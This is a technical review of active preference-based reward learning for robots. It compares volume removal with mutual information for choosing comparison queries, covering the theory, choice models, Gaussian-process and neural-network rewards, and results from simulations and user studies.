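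The proof printed in the papers mistakenly squares the answer probabilities under each ω and then averages them over the belief, whereas the sampled objective averages first and then squares. Both orders give the same upper bound, so the theorem still holds, but the scores can be very different. Bıyık and colleagues compare a question that is a coin flip under every ω with one whose answer is nearly certain under each ω, with the belief split evenly between the two answers. They say that volume removal rates the two questions equally, which is correct if the averaging comes first. In the printed order, the coin flip would score 0.5 and the other question almost 0. Bıyık repeats the printed version in the main text of the dissertation but averages first in an appendix, where the score for a pair is 2p(1 − p).

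### Three pairs of arm movements

The arm task from the earlier sections shows what the scores miss. Take again the two candidates that a demonstration left equally probable, ω = (−0.8, −0.4, 0.4) and ω′ = (−0.4, −0.8, 0.4), but with goal distance, height and block distance now in centimetres. The learner is considering three questions:

- **Pair 1** shows the same movement twice. The reward difference is 0 under both candidates.
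- **Pair 2** shows one movement that is 10 cm closer to the goal than the other, but also 10 cm higher. The difference is +4 under ω and −4 under ω′.
- **Pair 3** shows two movements that match except that the first stays 10 cm further from the block. The difference is +4 under both candidates.

Under the softmax model, a person picks the better option 98.2% of the time when the rewards differ by 4. For pair 2, the probability of picking the first option is therefore 0.982 under one candidate and 0.018 under the other, which averages to 0.5. Pair 1 also averages to 0.5, because its probability is 0.5 under both candidates. The average for pair 3 is 0.982. The expected volume removed is then 0.5 for pairs 1 and 2, and 0.035 for pair 3.

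Pairs 1 and 2 tie on volume removal, but only pair 2 would teach the learner anything. Its answer would usually raise the probability of the correct candidate from 50% to 98%, while the answer to pair 1 would leave it at 50%. Mutual information distinguishes the two pairs because it is 0.87 bits for pair 2 and zero for the others.

We can see why they tie by splitting the score in two. Write P for the probability that the person picks the first option under a given ω. Then

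2p(1 − p) = 2 E[P(1 − P)] + 2 Var(P)

where the expectation E and the variance Var are over the belief. The first term is large when the person's own answer is close to a coin flip. The second is large when different candidates predict different answers, which is what allows an answer to tell them apart. Volume removal adds the two terms, so it can't distinguish noise from disagreement.

| Pair | Reward difference under ω and ω′ | Noise in the answer | Disagreement between candidates | Volume score |
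|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +4 and −4 | 0.035 | 0.465 | 0.5 |
| 3 | +4 and +4 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |

### Identical, indistinguishable and predictable questions

Pair 1 is an identical-option query, so the person has no basis for answering it. The papers call this the trivial query, which misleadingly makes it sound easy to answer.

An indistinguishable query offers different options that the person finds almost equally good. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The robot begins with a uniform belief over speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, then asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would cut the range in half if people never made mistakes, but few people could tell those speeds apart.

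Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the person's favourite speed. Someone whose favourite is 8 metres per second picks 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time, but picks 7.5 over 2.5 more than 99% of the time. The second question is far more useful, but both are balanced around 5, so volume removal gives each a score of 0.5.

The options in an indistinguishable query don't have to look alike. Bıyık and colleagues show examples from the Driver and Tosser simulations, where volume removal generated queries whose two options were about equally good or equally bad. Two bad drives can go wrong in different ways and still leave a person with no clear preference.

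Pair 3 is a predictable query. The person can answer it easily, but the learner can already predict what they will probably choose. Volume removal avoids such questions because one answer is much more probable than the other. The only useless questions it tends to choose are those that compare identical or indistinguishable options.

### Why the problem grows as the belief narrows

When the belief is broad, candidates often make strongly opposed predictions about which option is better, so a balanced question can be very informative. As the belief narrows, the remaining candidates and their predictions become more similar, and a question can be balanced only if the options are nearly equal under most of the candidates.

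Suppose several answers have narrowed the two candidates in the arm example to (−0.62, −0.58, 0.4) and (−0.58, −0.62, 0.4). Pair 2 still shows the same two movements, one closer to the goal and the other lower, but the reward difference is now +0.4 under the first candidate and −0.4 under the second. Under each candidate, the probability of choosing the option with the higher reward is only 60%. The volume score is still 0.5, but the part that comes from disagreement between the candidates has fallen from 0.465 to about 0.02.

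To get back to reward differences of ±4, the learner would need movements that differ by a metre in both goal distance and height, which the arm may not be able to produce. It can find many other balanced pairs by choosing movements that the remaining candidates all rate about equally, such as two that trade a little extra height for a little less distance to the goal. Volume removal gives the learner no reason to prefer the few balanced pairs that would still separate the candidates.

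A strong demonstration prior can narrow the belief before the first question, so the learner reaches the stage where many balanced pairs are near-ties sooner than it would from a uniform belief. If the prior has concentrated on the wrong weights, a pair that the learner predicts is a near-tie may have a clear winner for the person, and the answer would be useful only by luck.

### The result depends on the choice model

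The theorem relies on the softmax giving each of K identical options a probability of 1/K. Bıyık and Sadigh also use a simpler likelihood function, which they introduced to speed up sampling. It is min(1, exp(ω · ψ)) when the person chooses A, with the sign of ψ reversed when they choose B. This clipped likelihood equals 1 for every ω that agrees with the answer and falls towards 0 as the disagreement grows.

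The clipped likelihood isn't a true probability, because when two options are equally good, each answer gets a value of 1 and the values add up to 2. It is always between one and two times the softmax probability. The error is fairly small when updating the belief, but it has a large effect on the scores.

With the clipped likelihood in place of the softmax, the cautious form of volume removal gives pair 1 a score of 0, because both answers have a likelihood of 1 under both candidates and so remove nothing. For pair 2, each answer has a likelihood of 1 under one candidate and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 under the other. The average is 0.51, so the score is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. For pair 3, the expected answer has a likelihood of 1 under both candidates and removes nothing. The surprising answer would remove 0.98, but the cautious form uses the lower figure, so the score is 0.

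With the clipped likelihood, the scores become 0, 0.49 and 0, so the useful question scores highest. An identical-option query now gets the worst possible score instead of the best. The score of pair 2 also falls as the candidates converge, from 0.49 to 0.16 when the reward differences shrink to ±0.4. This happens because the clipped likelihood removes mass only from weights that the answer contradicts, as in the original picture of cutting away one side, while the softmax also removes mass from weights that agree with the answer.

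It is unclear which function Sadigh and colleagues used to score queries in 2017. Their abstract describes the weights assigned to the candidates as log-concave, meaning that their logarithm never curves upwards, but both the softmax and the clipped likelihood have this property. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's 2017 dissertation, includes the same method and adds that this log-concave weighting approximates the objective. That may point to the clipped function, but it isn't conclusive.

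The 2018 paper by Bıyık and Sadigh states its objective more clearly. They define the answer probability as the softmax, write the objective in terms of that probability, and mention the clipped version only as a way to sample faster. If a program also used the clipped likelihood for scoring, the theorem about identical options wouldn't apply to it. The theorem shows a fault in the objective as Bıyık and colleagues wrote it in 2019 and 2020, but doesn't by itself show that every earlier learner had it.

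### Why the method still worked

If identical options get the top score, a learner that maximised volume removal perfectly could ask only useless questions. Yet in the early experiments, volume removal learned faster than choosing questions at random. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to local optima in the score. A search that starts from one pair of trajectories usually stops at a nearby local optimum without reaching a pair of identical options.

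This explanation is right about the search but understates how many good solutions there are. Under the softmax, any pair with p = 0.5 is a global maximum, including pair 2 in the arm example. The search can therefore find a global maximum and still return a useful question. *Asking Easy Questions* calls the trivial query "the global solution", while the 2020 article more accurately calls it "a global solution".

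The slope of the score helps explain why the search tends to keep the options different. For a pair, the score changes fastest when ψ moves along a weighted average of the candidates' weight vectors. Suppose the search starts with two random movements, and the learner expects the person to prefer the first. The search can balance the pair most easily by making the first movement a little worse, or the second a little better, on features the candidates agree about. Differences on features they disagree about can stay mostly the same. The slope becomes zero once the pair is balanced, so it doesn't push the search further towards identical options. This explanation is rough because the learner adjusts the robot's actions, which may change several features at once.

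In a blog post about the 2018 work, Stanford AI Lab reports that its simulations showed local optima can also impair the method. An incomplete search can stop at a poor question as easily as at a good one, and the volume score doesn't distinguish between them. A better search algorithm might not help either, because a question that comes closer to maximizing volume removal isn't necessarily more informative.

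Choosing from a prepared set of queries avoids exact copies if the set contains none, but near-ties remain. Bıyık and Sadigh's batch method samples 500,000 pairs of trajectories, keeps the 200 with the highest scores and selects ten to ask together. Their simplest version takes the top ten. In their illustration, these pairs cluster near the centre of the space of feature differences, where they say the entropy of the answer is high. They consider this redundant because similar questions repeat each other's information. If the centre represents ψ = 0, the options within each pair are also nearly the same.

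A better version groups the candidates and picks one query from each group. Another keeps only the queries on the outer boundary of the high-scoring set before grouping, which tends to remove pairs with small feature differences. The Stanford AI Lab reports that, in a simple simulated system, the top-ten version performed worst, grouping did better, and grouping only the boundary queries did best. The lab credits the greater variety of queries. Avoiding near-ties may also have helped, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

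### What the near-optimality guarantee promises

Bıyık and Sadigh state that a greedy volume-removal learner is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To guarantee 95% as much volume, for example, it needs about three times as many questions. Their batch version multiplies this by the batch size, so with ten questions per batch it needs about 30 times as many. This bound is pessimistic because the proof assumes that nine of the ten questions in each batch remove nothing.

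The proof uses submodularity, or diminishing returns, to show that choosing the best single question at each step can't do too much worse than planning the whole sequence. But a learner can remove a lot of unnormalised volume without learning anything.

Suppose a learner asks ten questions that each offer two identical options. Every answer halves the unnormalised mass, so ten answers remove 99.9% of the volume, yet the normalised belief is still exactly the demonstration prior. Ten two-way questions have 1,024 possible answer sequences, and the earlier proof applies to whole sequences just as it does to single answers, with K = 1,024. The maximum expected removal for any such plan is therefore 1 − 1/1,024, which the ten useless questions achieve.

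A guarantee based on the clipped likelihood would mean more, because volume would be removed only from weights that the answers contradict. Bıyık and Sadigh state theirs for the softmax and ignore errors from the clipped approximation, from sampling the weights and trajectories, and from failing to find the highest-scoring query. The guarantee therefore applies to a learner that always finds the highest-scoring query, and that learner could ask about identical options every time. The learners in the experiments usually avoided this because their searches were imperfect.

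## Mutual information and why it favours questions people can answer

Volume removal scores any question highly if its answer is hard to predict, whether because the learner doesn't know the person's weights or because the person would be undecided whatever their weights. Bıyık and colleagues instead used mutual information, which subtracts the second kind of uncertainty from the score.

### Two forms of the objective

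The mutual information between the reward weights ω and the answer q is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief:

I(ω; q) = H(ω) − E[H(ω | q)]

Here H(ω) is the entropy of the current belief and H(ω | q) is its entropy after answer q. The expectation weights each answer by the probability the learner assigns to it. A single surprising answer can leave the learner less certain, but the average entropy after an answer is never higher than H(ω).

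This form describes the learner's goal, but it is slow to compute because the learner would have to work out a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate question. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) reject two similar look-ahead objectives because each would need a fresh batch of samples for each new belief.

Mutual information is symmetric, which offers a way out. The answer reveals as much about the weights as the weights reveal about the answer, so

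I(ω; q) = H(q) − E[H(q | ω)]

H(q) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. H(q | ω) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, so it measures how undecided a person with those weights would be. The learner can compute both terms for every candidate question using one batch of samples from its current belief.

With two options, H(q) and the volume score both rise as the probability of the first answer approaches one half, so they rank pairs in the same order. The methods differ only because mutual information subtracts the person's own uncertainty.

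### Computing the score from samples

Bıyık and colleagues derive the estimator by applying Bayes' rule inside the first form. An answer changes the probability of ω by the factor P(q | Q, ω) / p(q), and mutual information is the expected logarithm of that factor. Replacing p(q) with an average over M samples gives

I ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_ω P(q | Q, ω) log₂ [M P(q | Q, ω) / Σ_ω′ P(q | Q, ω′)]

Consider pair 2 from the previous section, with the two candidates as the only samples:

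1. The probability of choosing the first option is 0.982 under one candidate and 0.018 under the other.
2. Their average is 0.5.
3. Dividing each probability by the average and taking logarithms gives 0.97 and −4.80.
4. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 0.982 × 0.97 − 0.018 × 4.80 = 0.87.
5. The second option also contributes 0.87, by symmetry. Adding the two and dividing by M = 2 gives a score of 0.87 bits.

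The second form gives the same result and shows where it comes from:

| Pair | Learner's uncertainty about the answer | Person's own uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical options) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (useful) | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 3 (predictable) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

Identical options now get the lowest possible score instead of the highest. Pair 3 is as easy to answer as pair 2 but scores zero, so being easy to answer does not by itself raise a pair's score.

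Bıyık and colleagues note that mutual information requires computation of the same order as volume removal. Both objectives use the probability of each answer under each sample, which means 2,000 probabilities for a pair of trajectories and 1,000 samples. Mutual information adds a logarithm for each probability.

### When the belief is concentrated

After several answers, we can often approximate the belief by a Gaussian with mean ω̂ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how the weights are correlated. The reward difference between the two options, ω · ψ, is then also Gaussian, with mean ω̂ · ψ and variance ψᵀΣψ. The sign of the mean shows which option the learner expects the person to prefer, and the variance measures how much the reward difference varies across plausible weights.

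A pair is balanced when the mean is zero, and every balanced pair gets the top volume score whatever its variance. Mutual information depends heavily on the variance, as these balanced pairs show for β = 1:

| Standard deviation of the reward difference | Volume score | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

At a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner would need more than 500 such answers to gain one bit.

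For small variances, a simple formula approximates the score:

I ≈ 0.72 P(1 − P) ψᵀΣψ

P is the probability that a person with weights ω̂ picks the first option. Balanced pairs still have an advantage, because P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, but a larger variance can make up for a lack of balance. Suppose the learner expects the first option with 80% confidence in one pair and 50% in another. If the first pair has twice the standard deviation, it scores about 2.6 times as high. The previous section split the volume score into noise plus disagreement. For a concentrated belief, mutual information is roughly 0.72 times the disagreement divided by the noise.

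Canal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They study a person's tastes in items such as foods, and model the answers with the same logistic curve. For balanced questions, they prove a lower bound on the information gain that rises with the standard deviation multiplied by a constant for how reliably the person answers. In a two-page summary of the work, they call their bounds nearly tight, but this is true only when the standard deviation is very large. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound for balanced questions guarantees about 0.00007 bits, roughly a twenty-seventh of the actual gain. The result supports looking for a large variance, but it is little help in estimating how much information a typical question will provide.

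Two proposed scores approximate mutual information. The first rewards a large standard deviation and penalises imbalance. It is easier to analyse than mutual information, but using it to choose from a pool of pairs takes about as much computation. The second takes less computation. It replaces the imbalance penalty with the distance between the belief's mean and the boundary where the two options are equally good, so it needs only the belief's mean and covariance. In simulations with 10,000 foods, both scores performed about as well as maximising mutual information, and clearly better than random questions.

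A designer who can create new items in their setting can balance a question in any direction. But with the linear reward in this method, ψ fixes both the mean and the variance, so a pair can be balanced only if ψ is perpendicular to ω̂. After demonstrations alone, under the short formula, these are the directions that the demonstrations left undetermined. Among balanced pairs, mutual information favours those with large feature differences.

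However, lower entropy doesn't guarantee a smaller error in the weights. Canal and colleagues show that low entropy goes with a belief of small volume, measured by the determinant of its covariance. That volume can be small because one direction is almost certain, even if another is still very uncertain. It can also shrink because the learner has learned a weight that hardly affects the robot's behaviour, which is why some later objectives score behaviour instead.

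### The choice model determines what counts as easy

The learner uses the choice model to calculate how hard a question is for the person. It never measures this difficulty, so a wrong model can make a hard question look easy.

The plate-reaching robot from the previous section shows how strongly mutual information depends on β. The robot can ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, or between 2.5 and 7.5. At β = 1, the first question is worth 0.007 bits and the second 0.74. If the designer sets β to 100, and so assumes that people can reliably detect very small differences in reward, both questions are worth about 0.998 bits. As β grows, the person's own uncertainty falls towards zero for almost all weights, leaving only H(q). Mutual information then ranks pairs as volume removal does and no longer favours easy questions.

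Suppose the learner uses β = 1 for pair 2, but the person is noisier than that, with a true β of 0.25. The person picks the better option only 73% of the time, not 98%, so the question yields 0.16 bits instead of 0.87. The bigger problem is that the learner then puts 98% on one candidate after the answer, although the evidence justifies only 73%. That candidate is wrong in 27% of cases.

The mistake also affects the next question. Once the learner puts 98% on one candidate, asking about pair 2 again scores only 0.09 bits, so it will probably ask about something else. As with demonstrations, assuming too low a β does less harm. A learner that assumes β = 0.25 when the true value is 1 moves only to 73% after an answer that should move it to 98%.

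Canal and colleagues tested a different kind of mismatch by generating the simulated answers with Gaussian noise while the learner still assumed logistic noise. Errors increased for all methods, but mutual information and its approximations still did best. Because they had fitted the noise level of each model to the same data, they showed tolerance to the wrong shape of noise but did not test the wrong amount.

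Even with the right β, the choice model depends only on differences in reward. Two long clips may be hard to compare because the important moment is brief or the viewer has to remember the first clip while watching the second. The objective doesn't include these difficulties unless the designer adds them to the model.

Choosing questions by mutual information can't always avoid near-ties either. When the two candidates in the arm example have nearly converged, pair 2 provides only 0.03 bits, but it may still be the best question available if the robot can't produce movements that differ more.

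### Letting people answer "About Equal"

Forcing a choice between two nearly equal options produces an answer that is mostly noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore test a version with a third answer, "About Equal". They adapt a model published by Krishnan in 1977, which adds a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. The probability of choosing A over B becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

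with A and B exchanged for P(B). The probability of the third answer is

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(A) P(B)

The three probabilities sum to 1. At δ = 0, "About Equal" has probability zero and the model reduces to the ordinary softmax. A larger δ makes "About Equal" more likely, especially when the rewards are close.

The researchers set δ = 1 in most of their experiments. When the options are identical, each trajectory is then chosen with probability 0.27 and "About Equal" with probability 0.46. Volume removal gives its top score only when all answers are equally likely, so identical options no longer reach it. Other pairs still can, such as one whose reward difference is +1.3 under one candidate and −1.3 under the other, which gives each answer an average probability of about one third.

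| Reward difference under the two candidates | Volume score | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (identical options) | 0.64 | 0 |
| +1.3 and −1.3 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| +4 and −4 (pair 2) | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The third answer therefore only partly helps volume removal. A moderately useful question now gets the highest volume score, but the question with identical options still scores higher than the most informative of the three.

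The remedy also depends on the threshold δ. For identical options, the probability of "About Equal" is tanh(δ/2), the highest for any pair. If δ is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), this probability is at most one third, so no other pair can make the three answers more evenly balanced, and identical options remain a global maximum of volume removal. Under mutual information, they score zero for every δ because the answer doesn't depend on ω.

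Real people will have different thresholds, which the learner won't know in advance. Bıyık and colleagues treat δ as another unknown and update the belief over ω and δ together. The exact objective counts only information about ω, but it needs a separate batch of weight samples for every sampled δ. Their faster version counts information about both, so it may use some questions to learn the threshold. They tested it with 100 simulated people whose thresholds ranged from 0 to 2. Questions with the third answer still led to faster learning than forced choices, though knowing δ helped further. The same approach can learn β, which would reduce the risk of assuming the person is more reliable than they are.

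### The withdrawn guarantee

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues gave greedy selection by mutual information the same guarantee as volume removal, but for information instead of volume. The proof assumed a finite set of questions and no sampling error. They withdrew the guarantee in the 2020 article because the proof relied on submodularity alone, and mutual information is submodular but not adaptively submodular.

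The journal version of *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2011) describes submodularity, or diminishing returns, as the property that an element helps a small set more than it helps a larger set containing it. When a function has this property, picking the best element at each step produces a near-optimal set, a 1978 result by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher that the paper cites. Mutual information has this property if we average over the answers, so adding a comparison to a list of ten is worth no more, on average, than adding it to just the first five comparisons on that list.

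That result applies to a learner that chooses all its questions before hearing any answers. A learner that reacts to answers needs a stronger property, which Golovin and Krause (2010) call adaptive submodularity. It requires that the expected benefit of a question not grow after any particular sequence of answers, whereas ordinary submodularity constrains only the average. Golovin and Krause prove that a greedy learner is competitive with the best adaptive plan if the objective has this property.

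A small example shows how mutual information violates this condition. Suppose a demonstration prior puts 98% on candidate X and 1% each on Y and Z, and people never make mistakes. A question that separates Z from X and Y is worth 0.08 bits if the learner asks it first, because the learner is almost sure of the answer. Now suppose the learner first asks a question that separates X from Y and Z. There is a 98% chance that the answer confirms X, which makes the question about Z worthless, and a 2% chance that it rules out X, which makes the question about Z worth a full bit. The average value of the question about Z falls from 0.08 to 0.02 bits, as submodularity requires, but its value after an answer that rules out X is more than twelve times its original value.

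Misleading demonstrations can cause surprises like this, and a greedy learner can undervalue the questions that would then be useful. Without adaptive submodularity, the 2019 proof doesn't cover greedy selection, though greedy selection may still perform well.

Other theory offers weaker support. Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Information Maximization*, noted that little was known about greedy information maximisation with noisy observations. They proved a bound that depends on how well outcomes can be told apart despite the noise. They also found cases where the greedy rule fails to select informative tests because this separation is too small, as it would be for near-tied trajectories.

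Canal and colleagues bound the number of questions that their balanced, high-variance rule needs to shrink the belief to a given volume. The bound matches the best possible rate when answers contain no noise and gets worse as noise increases. It assumes that the learner can construct any question. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (Li and Zhao, 2024) analyses greedy rules that use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data depend on the unknown parameters. Its results concern maximum likelihood estimates, which don't use a prior, so they don't address the effect of starting from demonstrations.

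### Gaussian-process rewards

Everything so far assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features. With a more flexible reward, the objective is the same, but the learner needs another way to represent its belief.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) model the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They assume that the rewards of any set of trajectories are jointly Gaussian and that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The reward can therefore peak at a moderate speed, which a weighted sum of features can't express if speed is the only relevant feature.

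Sampling is less convenient here. One sampled weight vector gives the reward of every trajectory, but a Gaussian process requires new samples for each trajectory considered. The researchers avoid sampling by using a choice model called the probit, which adds Gaussian noise with variance 2σ² to the reward difference. Mutual information then has a closed-form approximation that depends only on the mean and variance of the reward difference, the same two quantities as before. For a balanced pair with variance g, the approximation works out as

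I ≈ 1 − 1 / √(1 + g / (π ln 2 · σ²))

Identical options have g = 0 and score zero. The paper's printed formula has 2g in place of g, apparently because one of its terms uses half the noise variance that the choice model specifies. This error overstates the value of many questions, and can assign as much as a quarter of a bit to an unbalanced pair whose reward difference the learner already knows exactly.

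The method still performed well in a study where ten people taught a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf. Each person gave the eight targets different scores, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 74% of held-back answers, compared with 62% for both a linear reward with chosen questions and a Gaussian process with random ones. People rated its shots 6.9 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.4 for the linear reward and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions. The accuracy figures are rough because each person answered only five test questions, but the ratings also favour the Gaussian process with chosen questions.

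The comparison between the two Gaussian processes supports choosing questions by mutual information. The linear reward did poorly simply because its best shot always lies at the edge of the robot's range, even if the person's favourite target is in the middle. None of these learners began with demonstrations, and Bıyık and colleagues (2020) say that adding demonstrations to a Gaussian process might not be straightforward.

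### Neural-network rewards

A neural network can learn from more detailed inputs, but it has far more parameters than a linear reward. Even a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has over 4,000 weights between those layers alone, so drawing samples from a belief over its parameters is slow.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, address this with a method called PreferenceEKF. It restricts the belief to a small set of directions in which the parameters can vary:

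1. The learner trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and records how the parameters change during training.
2. It extracts the 200 main directions of change and starts with a Gaussian belief over positions along them.
3. It draws 100 networks from this belief and uses the same sampled estimator as before, with networks in place of weight vectors, to pick a question from a pool of 150,000.
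4. After the answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. The filter replaces the curved choice model with a straight-line approximation near the current estimate, then shifts the estimate in proportion to how far the answer differed from the prediction.

Each update uses only the latest answer, so the learner doesn't have to retrain on all the earlier ones.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot behaviour that includes simulated walking, pen twirling and maze navigation. Simulated people answered 60 questions per task and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. Each learned reward was scored by how much probability it gave to the answers in a separate test set. PreferenceEKF learned significantly faster than three alternatives: an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which randomly disables parts of one network) and a Laplace approximation.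 It performed about as well as a Markov chain sampler applied to the network's last layer, but took 12 minutes on average, compared with 780 for the sampler.

The gain from choosing the questions was much smaller. PreferenceEKF did only slightly better with mutual information than with random questions, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). For the ensemble, choosing questions made a large and significant difference. Much of PreferenceEKF's advantage therefore came from how it represented and updated its belief.

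Selecting questions by the entropy of the predicted answer alone, which ranks pairs the same way volume removal does, performed worst overall. Selecting by how much the sampled networks disagreed did better, and mutual information did best. The comparison supports subtracting the person's own uncertainty from that entropy, as mutual information does, even though the benefit over random questions was small for PreferenceEKF.

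Noisy answers can also cause problems for the filter, which has a setting for how much noise to expect. When this setting was too low and the initial belief too broad, the filter adjusted too much to individual answers. Its predictions improved for a few questions and then steadily got worse.

Real answers were harder to learn from than simulated ones. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from many human annotators, none of the five methods predicted the labels well, and none learned faster with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which a single Gaussian belief can't represent. The annotators' mistakes may instead have departed from the assumed choice model, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

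The method also worked with images. On three tasks from V-D4RL, the visual version of the benchmark, it used a pretrained network to summarise the images and started with 150 labelled comparisons instead of eight. It performed about as well as the ensemble. Choosing questions worked better on average than asking random ones, though not consistently across tasks.

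## Tests of the two objectives in simulation and with people

The case for mutual information so far is mostly mathematical. Unlike volume removal, mutual information doesn't give high scores to pairs that people can't tell apart. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, first with simulated people and then with real ones. The 2020 article and Bıyık's dissertation report the same experiments, so the three publications contain one set of results.

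### Simulated people

The simulations covered four tasks. Driver, Tosser and the simulated Fetch arm have four features each. For the Fetch arm, the researchers added average speed to three features based on distance. The fourth task is a linear dynamical system, an abstract system whose next state is a weighted sum of its current state and the action. Its six state variables are its features.

For each task, the researchers drew 100 weight vectors of length 1 at random and simulated a person with each. The simulated people answered according to the softmax, or the three-answer model with δ = 1 when "About Equal" was available. The learner chose its questions from 500,000 pairs of random movements that the researchers had generated in advance. Before each question, it scored every pair using 100 samples from its belief.

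The learner always finds the highest-scoring pair in the pool, so a difference in results between the objectives can't come from a search that stopped too early. Randomly generated pairs are also very unlikely to contain two identical movements, so if volume removal does badly here, near-ties are a more likely cause than exact copies.

Bıyık and colleagues found that mutual information led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks, with and without the "About Equal" option, although the option helped volume removal a great deal. The standard errors in their plots of weight-alignment scores are too small to see at most points.

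The researchers also counted how often each simulated person picked the worse option. The table gives the averages, with mutual information first and volume removal second:

| Task | Wrong answers, forced choice | Wrong answers, "About Equal" allowed | "About Equal" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 and 6.0 | 1.1 and 2.8 | 6.3 and 11.4 |
| Driver | 3.5 and 5.3 | 1.7 and 2.2 | 9.0 and 11.0 |
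| Tosser | 3.3 and 5.6 | 1.3 and 2.0 | 8.8 and 10.7 |
| Fetch | 3.5 and 5.1 | 1.6 and 2.1 | 9.1 and 11.3 |

With forced choices, volume removal produced between 1.5 and 2.1 times as many wrong answers as mutual information. However, the 2019 paper adds that mutual information did only slightly better than random questions (the 2020 article omits this). The questions mutual information chooses are therefore easier than those of volume removal, but not unusually easy. Random pairs often contain one clearly better option, so the person can answer easily, but the learner can also easily predict the answer. Mutual information keeps errors about as low as random questions do, while asking questions whose answers the learner can't predict.

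The third answer reduces wrong answers partly because people can choose it instead of guessing. It is still informative, since it suggests that the two rewards are close. When Bıyık and colleagues made the learner discard such answers, it learned more slowly in Driver, Tosser and Fetch, though the effect in the linear system was very small.

Mutual information reduced errors most in the early questions, probably in part because the starting belief was uniform. Under a uniform belief, all pairs score the same on volume removal, so sampling noise largely determines that method's first question. Mutual information instead starts with a pair whose features differ widely, and such pairs tend to be easier to answer.

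The researchers then repeated the comparison without the pool, letting the learner optimise the robot's actions directly. They used the linear system, Driver and Tosser, but left out Fetch because its many control inputs made the optimisation too slow. The learner again learned faster with mutual information than with volume removal for both types of answer, and the "About Equal" option again helped with both objectives. Mutual information's advantage therefore doesn't depend on having a pool, even though volume removal can benefit from an imperfect search that stops before reaching a useless question.

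### Real people

For the user studies, Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for Driver and Tosser and another 12 for a physical Fetch robot. They simplified the Fetch task by dropping the speed feature and having the arm move directly to its final position.

To encourage consistent answers, the researchers first had participants rank the features, which were described in plain language. Each participant then answered 30 forced-choice questions, 15 chosen using each objective. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and did not tell participants which objective had produced each question.

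After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the choice was easy, and said whether they could tell the two options apart. At the end of the Driver and Tosser sessions, they watched two trajectories, each optimised for the weights that a different method had learned, and rated how much they agreed that the mutual information trajectory suited them better.

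| Measure | Driver | Tosser | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions with mutual information | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Fewer indistinguishable pairs with mutual information | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | No significant difference reported |
| Preference for the behaviour learned by mutual information | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | Not tested |

Real people may not follow the softmax, so a learner could do well in simulation and still ask confusing questions if it misjudged which choices people find hard. But participants found the information gain questions easier in all three settings. Volume removal gave them several pairs that they couldn't tell apart.

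The ratings of ease are less conclusive than their p-values make them appear. Bıyık and colleagues average the ratings over all questions and users and compare them with a two-sample test, whereas they use a paired test for the indistinguishable pairs. They therefore seem to have treated each rating as a separate observation, which in Driver would mean 225 ratings per method from only 15 people. Ratings from the same person are related, so these are weaker evidence of how new people would respond than 225 independent ratings would be.

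In the final preference test, participants said whether they agreed that "trajectory A", the papers' label for the behaviour learned by mutual information, was better. People tend to agree with survey statements, which would have favoured mutual information if its behaviour was always labelled A, and the papers don't mention swapping the labels. Each person also judged only one pair of learned behaviours per task.

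The evidence for faster learning comes from the simulations. The study with people measured ease and satisfaction with the result, but not learning speed. The researchers couldn't calculate an alignment score because nobody knows a participant's true weights, and they don't report how well each set of learned weights predicted new answers.

### How much depends on the simulated answers

The simulated people used the same choice model as the learner, with the same rationality coefficient and threshold δ. This helps both objectives, since both use the model to update the belief. But mutual information relies on the model more, because it also uses the model to estimate how undecided the person will be. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the choice model limits their method.

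The comparison also covers only one level of noise. The researchers scaled each feature to have a variance of 1 under random actions and gave every simulated person weights of length 1. Together, these choices determine how often the simulated people make mistakes. As β grows, the two objectives come to rank pairs in the same order, so mutual information should have a smaller advantage with people who rarely make mistakes. The seven participants in the study by Ghosal and colleagues answered comparisons almost perfectly, so it is unclear how much a better objective would have helped them.

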